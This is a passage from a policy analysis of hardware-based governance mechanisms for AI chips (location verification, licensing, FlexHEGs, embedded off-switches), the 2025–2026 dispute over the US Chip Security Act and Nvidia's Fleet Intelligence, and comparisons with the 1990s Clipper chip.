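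A cheaper approach would use counters already in the H100, which record operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed the counters to help find faults and software can access them through the firmware. They might be enough for a cloud company that has agreed to cooperate with its regulator.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones at the frontier of AI. If manufacturers seriously started in January 2027, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The reports' goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 therefore looks unrealistic for this version. Replacing an existing part, such as the network card that connects a chip to the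 rest of the data center, could be faster, but the new part might be easier for the owner to bypass.

### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design would do less than a FlexHEG but be harder to circumvent. It would only stop a chip that has no current license, without measuring or evaluating its workload, and would do so at thousands of points on the chip at once.

Each place is a small circuit called a security block, which performs some simple but necessary task, such as directing data to the right part of the chip. The block works as follows:

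1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and will not perform its task.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends this number to whoever authorizes the chip.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

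The chip therefore stops unless somebody keeps renewing its license. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. It is 128 bits long, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is less than 1 in 10^25.

The main benefit is redundancy. An attacker may need to defeat only one check in firmware, but with this design would have to disable most of the blocks without disrupting the tasks they perform, then repeat this for every chip. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

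Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit. Even a block three times as large would take up only 1.5 percent of the chip, so this probably does not rule out the design. A bigger problem is that the design has not been built. Manufacturers would have to include it in a new generation of chips, and they could not add it to chips they had already sold.

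### Who would hold the keys

The designs differ most in who has to keep a secret and how much that secret controls:

| Design | Data that leaves the chip | Who holds the keys | Who can change the rules | What a thief could do with a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed replies, whose delay the landmark measures | Each chip holds its own key, and the manufacturer holds the key for signing firmware | The regulator or company that runs the checks | Answer from an approved place on behalf of a chip that is somewhere else |
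| Offline licensing | A request for a license | The manufacturer or a regulator | The license issuer, or the manufacturer through new firmware | Issue licenses, or sign firmware without the check |
| FlexHEG | Signed statements about the chip's work | Each guarantee processor holds its own key, and chosen parties hold the keys for approving updates | Anyone from the owner alone to a group of governments | Make false statements for one device, or change the rules on many if enough update keys leak |
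| Embedded off-switch | Random numbers from the security blocks | The authorizer | The authorizer, by changing the conditions for renewal | Issue unlimited licenses for every chip that accepts the key |

Location verification has the least dangerous keys, since a stolen chip key affects only one chip. But an attacker who controls a landmark could falsify the measurements for every chip the landmark checks. CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, such as a manufacturer not wanting to report its own customers.

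The authorizer's key for an off-switch is much more valuable. The matching public key is built into the chip's circuits and cannot be replaced, so someone who stole the authorizer's key could license those chips for as long as they lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign each license. Requiring several signatures would also make it harder for one government to misuse the switch.

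Losing the key would be even worse for owners. If someone destroyed every copy, no one could issue new licenses, and all the chips that depended on the key would permanently stop working. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But each backup must also be guarded, so the authorizer has to balance the risk of theft against the risk of loss.

The authorizer would also have to be available all the time. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licenses per block each day, which comes to 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Licenses that last several days would keep a data center running through a short network failure. They would not help if it lost power as well, because every allowance returns to zero when the chip is switched off. Petrie suggests a satellite link or physical delivery of licenses for emergencies.

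Some versions of the security block avoid public-key cryptography, in case a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery breaks it. Each of these blocks shares a secret with the authorizer instead. The authorizer would need a database of every chip's secret, which the main design avoids.

Petrie does not specify who the authorizer should be, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options. FlexHEGs could require approval from a group of states before anyone changed the rules. This would prevent a single government from imposing new rules on chip owners, but the group might be unable to agree on an urgent change.

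### Physical attacks

All four designs have to work in a building the chip's owner controls. A cloud customer who attacks a chip usually does so through software, but an owner can open the chip, measure it and interfere with its power supply. Ansari notes that the H100's existing protections were designed to isolate cloud customers from one another, not to protect the chip from its owner.

The main physical threat to location verification is that an owner could extract the chip's private key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, because an attacker cannot copy these differences the way they could copy a key. The method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

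Firmware licensing depends on the chip checking a signature correctly when it starts. An attacker who disturbs the power at the right moment can make some chips skip the check. Embedded off-switches reduce this danger by repeating the check in thousands of places. A FlexHEG enclosure is supposed to detect the intrusion first, then erase the device's keys and possibly destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues want this response to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

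How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three kinds:

- Companies trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for mistakes in software, which existing techniques can largely prevent.
- Well-funded groups could carry out some physical attacks, but would find it expensive to repeat them on many chips.
- Governments have laboratories that can alter individual circuits, though doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical even for them.

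A few unlocked chips would not be enough to train a leading model, so Petrie aims to stop unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, even by a secret project with $1 billion to spend. The greater danger from a government is tampering with the design or the factory, since one change there could affect every chip produced. Ansari concludes that a treaty should require chips on which a break-in leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can break into.

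### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 governance mechanisms by how ready they are. Seven of the mechanisms monitor chips, six verify claims about chips, and seven enforce rules. Some have two ratings because a simple version is much closer to ready than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A production system or functioning prototype exists | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
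| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location verification in software, a chip registry |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, FlexHEG statements, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Several governments jointly approving each training run by cryptographic signature |

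Ansari compared these ratings with what different kinds of regulation would need, and found that the mechanisms most important for a treaty are the least mature. Records from cloud companies are often enough for a national regulator, because it can inspect the companies and punish false reports. Under a treaty, each country would want evidence that did not depend on the other's companies or officials. Metering on the chip, proof of training and built-in enforcement could provide such evidence, but all three still need research.

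Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not hardware tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so unpublished work by chip companies could be further along. The general pattern is still convincing because it follows from how the mechanisms work. Measuring a delay takes only a small change to a chip that can already sign messages, whereas proving what thousands of chips have computed takes new hardware and protection against its owners.

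Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use, or five and a half to eight years in total. This is similar to Petrie and Aarne's range for FlexHEGs, but Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent.

The delay matters because mandatory features are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production, and its main competitors are Samsung and Intel, so a rule accepted by a handful of governments could reach almost every new chip. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers. Developers are also learning to train models on computers spread over several continents, though Ansari's largest example had only 10 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. If either trend continues, many developers could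 stop needing the chips that contain the most powerful features before those features are ready.

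## The dispute over mandatory chip tracking, 2025–2026

Location verification was the first of these designs to be the subject of a major bill in Congress. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, and other members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The White House supported the general idea in July, when its AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

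### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are. The original bill gave the department 180 days after enactment to do so and, according to Transformer, did not specify how companies should track their chips.

Huizenga later wrote a more detailed version for that year's defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). This draft, dated 29 August, applied only to chips and computers marketed for AI data centers, so it left out graphics cards for games. It allowed four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

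- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps the chips under its secure control
- timed messages between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department finds can verify location with "significant confidence"

Only the timed messages require the chip itself to do anything, and a software or firmware update might be enough for that. If the department accepted audits and certifications, the Act might not add a new feature to any chip.

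Companies with export licenses would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. Within two years the department would assess possible improvements, including their cost and whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities. It would then have up to two more years to require any it identified, so the stricter rules might arrive four years after enactment.

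The August draft also contained a clause stating that nothing in the Act should be construed as requiring the department to demand mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing limits a device to a geographic area.) The same clause covered location verification built into hardware. Read literally, the clause only means that the department does not have to require these features, although supporters describe it as a ban. A future commerce secretary who wanted an off-switch could try to justify one as an improvement under the second stage. Opponents would have a good argument that Congress had not intended this, but the text does not settle the question.

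Congress did not pass the Act that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes and criticizes. The main requirement changed as follows:

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What the department must require |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification, with no specified method |
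| Huizenga's draft, August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification" |
| Committee version, March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |

The committee version sets a more useful goal, because the government mainly wants to know whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, not exactly where it is. But the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" lets the department accept weak methods if companies persuade it that better ones are impractical.

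Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, noticed that the committee version still allows "periodic" audits as one of about four options, without requiring them to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

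### China's summons over the H20

China's government was the first to react publicly to the idea of tracking. The dispute concerned the H20, a weaker data center chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within export limits. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and indicated in July that it would allow them again.

On 31 July, about two weeks after that reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit documents. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

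The Chip Security Act could not have added anything to the H20, since it was only a bill and Nvidia had designed the chip well before Cotton introduced it. But the agency's concern about future changes had some basis. Nvidia signs the firmware for chips it has already sold, and James Petrie, who had designed off-switches for AI chips, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key they would need for location tracking. A Chinese buyer could not be sure that Nvidia would never use that key on the US government's orders.

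### Nvidia's Clipper comparison and the reply

Nvidia answered a few days later with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any of the three. The company listed uses for its processors, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and argued that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors."

Nvidia devoted a section of the post to Clipper, calling it a "policy and technical failure." The company wrote that the chip had created central vulnerabilities and that the mere existence of government access had undermined users' confidence. Its claim that researchers had found flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software" is inaccurate. The flaw that Matt Blaze found in 1994 let users avoid escrow but did not let outsiders alter anyone's software.

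Nvidia directed the comparison mainly at hardware that could disable a chip, which the Chip Security Act did not require. In its post, the company did not discuss location verification. It accepted software that helps customers monitor and maintain their chips, provided that they know about it and consent, and wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." This left Nvidia free to offer tracking software later without contradicting itself, as long as customers could refuse it.

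The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, used that sentence in its reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have backdoors, off-switches or spyware, and gives three reasons why timed location checks are different from Clipper:

- They can run on existing chips after a software update, whereas Clipper was a new piece of hardware.
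- They reveal only a chip's approximate location, whereas Clipper gave officials access to the content of calls.
- Companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper was a classified program with a secret cipher.

The second difference is the clearest. Someone who obtained all the location records could use them to learn where a company keeps its chips, but not to read the company's data or see what model it was training.

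The third point is weaker than it looks. The Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, but by that definition Clipper had none either, because the White House announced the access on the first day. The claim that companies would control the process also depends on how the department used its powers. According to the Action Fund, location data would stay with companies unless they had a diversion or tampering to report. But the August draft let the department verify the location of exported chips itself, keep a government database of each chip's location and current user, though not necessarily a live one, and require license holders to supply the information.

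The Action Fund may also have been optimistic in expecting timed messages to locate a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). Light in fiber travels 80 km and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so a landmark would have to be close to the data center and the network would have to add almost no delay. The H100 demonstration with Google's data centers was accurate only to within 500 km.

### Industry objections and the committee vote

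Chip companies had opposed the bill before Nvidia wrote its post. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards first, and warned that the law could cost too much without achieving its goals, Transformer reported.

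They also pointed out that many data centers keep their computers disconnected from outside networks for security, so chips there could not answer a landmark server. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Some critics thought the 180-day deadline was far too short because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two or three years.

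Huizenga's draft dealt with several of these points. It doubled the time available, allowed audits for disconnected sites and required no hardware changes. It also required the commerce secretary to assess how competitive foreign AI chips were. If they became plentiful enough to undermine the purpose of tracking, the secretary could try to extend US export controls to them and, if that failed, waive the Act's requirements. The waiver shows that the sponsors took seriously the risk of losing customers to foreign suppliers.

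The trade groups' demand for evidence at global scale is harder to satisfy. The Action Fund called it a "Catch-22," because the same groups opposed the deployment that would produce the evidence. This is a fair criticism of waiting for a complete worldwide test, but a trial in a few countries could still measure false alarms and attempts to cheat before the rule applied everywhere.

The industry was still objecting in March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, had produced the longer deadlines. That is plausible but unproven, since legislators who wanted a workable system could have decided to extend the deadlines themselves.

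According to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster sponsored the bill, so the account helps his side, but it is consistent with Nvidia's public position. The Action Fund quotes the company as having already described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop."

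Nvidia could have believed both that tracking was possible and that it was a bad idea. The report does more to weaken the trade groups' argument that legislation should wait until years of study had shown tracking was feasible. It does not resolve their questions about cost, reliability and determined smugglers.

### Fleet Intelligence

By then, Nvidia was preparing to require tracking without waiting for Congress. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November) cited a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to register with Nvidia's monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the system for all "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States.

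Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for data center operators. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), it shows operators their GPUs around the world, monitors the condition of the systems, and uses cryptography to verify the GPUs' integrity. The service is free, and Nvidia has open-sourced the software.

In December 2025, when Nvidia was still developing the software, Reuters reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia would therefore operate the landmark servers itself, a conflict of interest that CSET later warned against.

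The customer can see the results for its own chips, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, can use the records in audits. Nvidia probably sees some of the data too, since it runs the service, but the company did not say in its announcement how much it sees or how long it would keep the records. It also did not describe a continuous feed to the government.

The announcement is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 2025 post, which called such software "optional," because a neocloud in Malaysia or France must now use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has not adopted the hardware controls it condemned, since Fleet Intelligence is still software and nothing in the announcement suggests that it can switch off a chip. Bloomberg called the wider compliance program a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, as Stanciuc noted.

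Nvidia made the announcement shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress about smuggling. Legislators wanted to ask about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation for smuggling chips into China, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. The announcement may have been an attempt to limit the political damage, but it still undermines the argument that tracking was impractical.

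The requirement will miss many chips. Nvidia reported that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data center GPUs, while one estimate puts the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000. The requirement does not apply to universities or to companies that buy chips for their own use, and smugglers have used both universities and shell companies. A smuggler who resells the chips will not run the software in China. Nvidia could notice that the chips have stopped reporting, but would then have to find out why. It plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, which would help.

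### The defense bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026, supporters were trying to add three export-control measures to the bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

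By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then had to agree on a common text. The Senate Banking Committee had jurisdiction over some of the chip measures, so its chairman, Tim Scott, could help or hinder them.

Huang's hearings strengthened the case for the measures. He had once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 1 December he spent nearly twelve hours before a House committee, mostly answering that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Two days later he appeared before Scott's committee, where Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual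 oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which a location check would not detect.

Scott first signaled his support for the chip measures that same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

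The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. The reports of an agreement to include the chip measures date from 3 and 4 December, so it is unconfirmed whether this text contains the Chip Security Act, or which version. The defense bill would still need approval by both chambers and the president's signature. If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026 with the committee's one-year deadline, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

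### How foreign buyers have reacted

Nvidia's strongest commercial argument is that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect of serving the US government. Transformer describes how a tracking mandate could make Huawei's chips more attractive and so defeat the administration's goal of having other countries depend on American AI technology. Most of the available evidence comes from China, where it is especially hard to interpret.

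Besides questioning Nvidia about the H20, Chinese authorities reduced its access to the Chinese market. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new data centers with state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. There are at least three possible reasons for these steps.

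One explanation is genuine fear of backdoors or tracking. The summons supports this, and any government would have reason to worry about running important computers on a rival's hardware. Another is China's wish to build its own chip industry. It had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips for years before the Chip Security Act was introduced, and Transformer cites reports that it planned to triple its production of AI chips in a year. The guidance on state-funded data centers fits this motive especially well, since it excluded all foreign suppliers, not only those whose chips were suspected of having a backdoor.

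The third reason is the export bans themselves. The United States had blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. A Chinese company that had planned a data center around the chip would have learned that Washington could cut off its supply at any time. It might choose a worse Chinese chip because the supply was more reliable, even if it was certain that Nvidia's chip contained no backdoor.

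The behavior of Chinese companies suggests that many of them still wanted American chips. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That was before the summons, but demand seems to have continued afterwards. The 600,000 H200 chips that Reuters reported in Hong Kong in 2026 were bound for the mainland, and Scott described Chinese developers renting chips in Southeast Asia. Renting puts a company's work on hardware that somebody else controls, so these developers presumably consider the performance worth the risk.

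Distrust may still have had an effect. Chinese officials may be more concerned about security, while developers are more concerned about getting enough computing power. Official guidance could then reduce Nvidia's sales even if few engineers shared the suspicion behind it. But China is a poor guide to what buyers elsewhere will do, because few other countries face the same export bans or have a domestic alternative that their government wants to protect.

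There is much less evidence from other countries. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware and has a regional hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new American rules would slow business with honest customers and could end up "vilifying an entire region." But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval.

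Rudometkin complained mainly about delay and extra paperwork, not about backdoors. In November 2026 BIS had introduced rules requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. His reaction supports the Action Fund's argument that verification can help exports, because customers may accept tracking in return for chips they could not otherwise get. But he is only one seller, and he spoke on the day of Nvidia's announcement, before customers had much time to respond.

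The 100,000 GPUs already on Fleet Intelligence are also weak evidence that customers accept monitoring. Nvidia did not disclose how many are outside the United States. Operators may have joined because the software helps them find faulty chips or, for some in Southeast Asia, because they needed partner status.

Customers outside China also have few alternatives. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet supply the world, and Transformer considered Huawei far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. Customers might therefore keep buying tracked chips only because they lack a better option. If Huawei or another supplier caught up, customers who had tolerated tracking might quickly switch.

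Nobody has sold the same AI chip with and without mandatory tracking, so there is no direct way to measure how many buyers tracking deters. Nvidia's new requirement may provide a partial test because it applies to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, while the new export licenses apply to only some countries. If orders fell from neoclouds in countries without the new license requirement but not from their American competitors, distrust of tracking would be a more likely cause. If orders fell only in Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries that need licenses, the licenses would be the more likely cause.

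## Which lessons of Clipper apply to AI chips

Supporters and opponents of governance features both cite Clipper, though few give it more than a paragraph. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favors such features, treats Clipper as an example of bad design. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts Clipper and its "severe privacy and security vulnerabilities" with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that lets the device run only legitimate system software. CNAS concludes that well-designed features need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors.

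The Secure Enclave is a flattering comparison because it mostly protects the phone's owner from other people, whereas a location check or an off-switch enforces a government's policy on the chip's owner. CNAS also mentions the security modules that some video games use to stop players from cheating. These are a closer example because their designers distrust the person who owns the hardware.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) blame Clipper's failure on worries about privacy and on technical weaknesses that could have caused leaks. They consider these concerns legitimate and expect people to be just as skeptical of anything that sounds similar, so they want strong protections against government abuse from the start.

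This advice is sensible, but it rests on an incomplete history. The flaw Blaze found did not expose anyone's calls, and Clipper also suffered from its price, low demand and competition from cheap software, which better safeguards would not have fixed. Whether good design is enough for an AI chip therefore depends partly on how the market for these chips differs from the 1993 market for secure telephones.

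### Six points of comparison

| Point | Clipper | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider gets | The content of calls | Approximate location, facts about the computation, or power to stop the chip, depending on the design |
| Users | Anyone with a telephone | Data center operators and, indirectly, their customers |
| Choice | Voluntary, but promoted through purchasing and export permission | Compulsory for exported chips if the Chip Security Act passes |
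| Substitutes | Free software and foreign products | Few comparable chips, though China is building up its own industry |
| Who holds the keys | Two federal agencies | The manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments |
| What a user gains by defeating the feature | Little, since using another cipher was easier | Use of a scarce and valuable chip |

Clipper let officials hear what people said, and none of the four chip designs has to reveal anything so private. A FlexHEG comes closest because it monitors the AI chip with a second processor that handles all the data, though its designers want it to report only a few facts. Offline licensing and embedded off-switches create a different risk because they let an outsider stop the hardware. Officials could not use Clipper to cut off a call, so its history offers little guidance on how chip owners would react to that power.

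The users differ too. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end data center AI chips. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, the researcher Heim explains that the export controls target these chips, and that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine. Most owners of data center chips are large organizations with lawyers and security staff, who can inspect what they buy far better than a telephone customer could. But their data centers also process the messages and records of people who had no say in choosing the chip, and a feature that exposed data would expose those people's data too.

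CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department encourage approved security features by exempting chips that have them from new export restrictions, much as the Clinton administration made Clipper products easier to export. The Chip Security Act would go further by making some form of verification compulsory for exported chips. Buyers could not ignore the feature, as they ignored Clipper, unless they could find comparable chips without it. But the government could no longer respond to objections, as NIST and Denning often did in 1994, by saying that nobody had to use the product.

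The incentive to cheat is much stronger for AI chips than it was for Clipper. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers partly by how much they fear discovery, from those who would be very anxious to avoid it to those who might not care. A feature that is good enough for an established cloud company could therefore be useless against a smuggler.

One of Clipper's technical weaknesses does not apply to AI chips, however. The police took no part in the telephone call, so they could not reject a false LEAF before the conversation began. A landmark server takes part in the location check and can reject a bad answer immediately, and a license issuer can refuse a request. Designers of governance features therefore do not have to rely on two users to check each other, though they still have to protect the chip's keys from its owner.

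### Substitutes for a controlled chip

Clipper competed with encryption software that anyone could copy at almost no cost. If Clipper failed because of that software, a governance feature in AI chips might survive, because chips can't be copied the way software can.

The difficulty of making a competing chip supports this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs over $500 million for one recent generation of manufacturing technology and over $700 million for the next. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. A company that wanted to avoid a governance feature could not easily design its own chip, and might still need TSMC to make it.

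But a developer does not need an identical chip to avoid the feature. It could use older chips that lack the feature, rent computing power from a company that complies with the rules, or use less computation. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) warns that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for any given ability. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

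With 100 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of that size would take at most

10^23 / (100 × 5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, so a project with 100 unlocked chips could escape notice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the similar objection that people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers, and can increasingly train modest ones on computers spread across several places.

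For small models, then, AI chips are in much the same position as Clipper, because people who want to avoid the feature have other ways to do the work. The comparison fails for the largest models, which still take many thousands of advanced chips. Heim and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction, and consider controls on computing most suitable for risks from a small number of very large models.

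The difference may not last. CSIS reports that China has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. It also cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If Chinese companies can eventually supply enough good chips, foreign customers will have an alternative, as Clipper's customers did. A mandate would therefore be most effective in its early years, when manufacturers have had the least time to test the features.

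### Trust in a sealed device

Some opponents argue from Clipper that owners will not trust an AI chip with a governance feature. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

- Clipper's buyers could not check what the sealed chip did or how officials would use their access.
- People avoid equipment that serves an outsider in ways they cannot check.
- Owners of AI chips with governance features would be in the same position.
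- Therefore, they will avoid those chips if they can.

The argument depends mostly on whether AI chip owners would be in the same position. With location verification, the owner can watch the network and see that the chip sends only short signed replies, but even a short reply can leak secrets. Clipper's LEAF was only 128 bits long, yet it could expose a whole conversation because it contained the session key. Malicious firmware could similarly hide an encryption key in a location reply. To rule this out, the owner would have to see the firmware's source code and confirm that the chip was running it.

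AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that advocates of location verification respond that iPhones and other consumer products already have location functions. This shows that many people accept the technology. But a mandatory check on an AI chip serves someone other than the chip's owner, while iPhone owners use the location function to find a lost phone and can turn it off.

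Trust is a harder problem for a FlexHEG, because the guarantee processor has access to all the data and owners would need to be sure that it reports only the permitted facts. The open design that Petrie and colleagues propose would give owners much better evidence than Clipper's buyers had from a secret review of the cipher.

Openness helps less with offline licensing and off-switches. An engineer may be able to confirm that such a chip sends out only license requests. But the owner also needs the issuer to keep approving those requests, and inspecting the hardware can't show whether the issuer will.

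Chip owners already have to trust the manufacturer to some extent, since Nvidia can sign new firmware for chips it has sold. A voluntary location check requires little additional trust. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published before the committee vote in March 2026, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location. It objects to a government mandate, which it says would give the impression that Washington is extending its control over American AI technology. So the same firmware might attract more suspicion if the government required it than if a company chose to add it.

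### Foreign buyers

CSIS uses Clipper to argue that mandatory features could reduce American companies' foreign sales. Its premises are that foreign buyers dislike equipment that Washington has some power over, and that they can buy from other suppliers. If both are true, at least some buyers will switch.

According to CSIS, European and Asian firms offered alternatives to Clipper, citing privacy and sovereignty, while American technology companies suffered "reputational damage and commercial losses." CSIS gives no figures for the losses. Foreigners did refuse Clipper, but few American companies had Clipper sales to lose, because AT&T's telephone device was the only finished product that used the chip. Software companies worried mainly about limits on exporting strong encryption without escrow. Clipper is therefore good evidence that foreign buyers dislike American access, but it is little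 help in estimating how many sales companies would lose because of a mandatory feature.

CSIS also compares AI chips to the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because they worried about American control through its software. They also worried about rising costs, so it is hard to tell how much the software mattered.

The premise that customers can buy from somebody else is weaker. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, "not necessarily because of technical superiority" but because customers may see their products as less political. That perception could be enough for a customer with modest needs. A company training a leading model would also need comparable performance, and CSIS names no European or Israeli chip that offers it.

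The foreign-sales argument is much stronger against offline licensing and off-switches than against location verification. Location verification places little burden on an honest buyer and could even increase sales. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could confirm that chips had stayed in a third country, it would have less reason to extend export restrictions to that country. The United States can already refuse to sell a country more chips, but an off-switch under its control would also let it disable the ones that country had bought. A foreign government would be unwise to run a hospital system or its armed forces on such chips.

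A FlexHEG could reduce this fear if the buyer's own government had a vote on the rules. This would probably reassure allies more than it would countries with no seat in the group.

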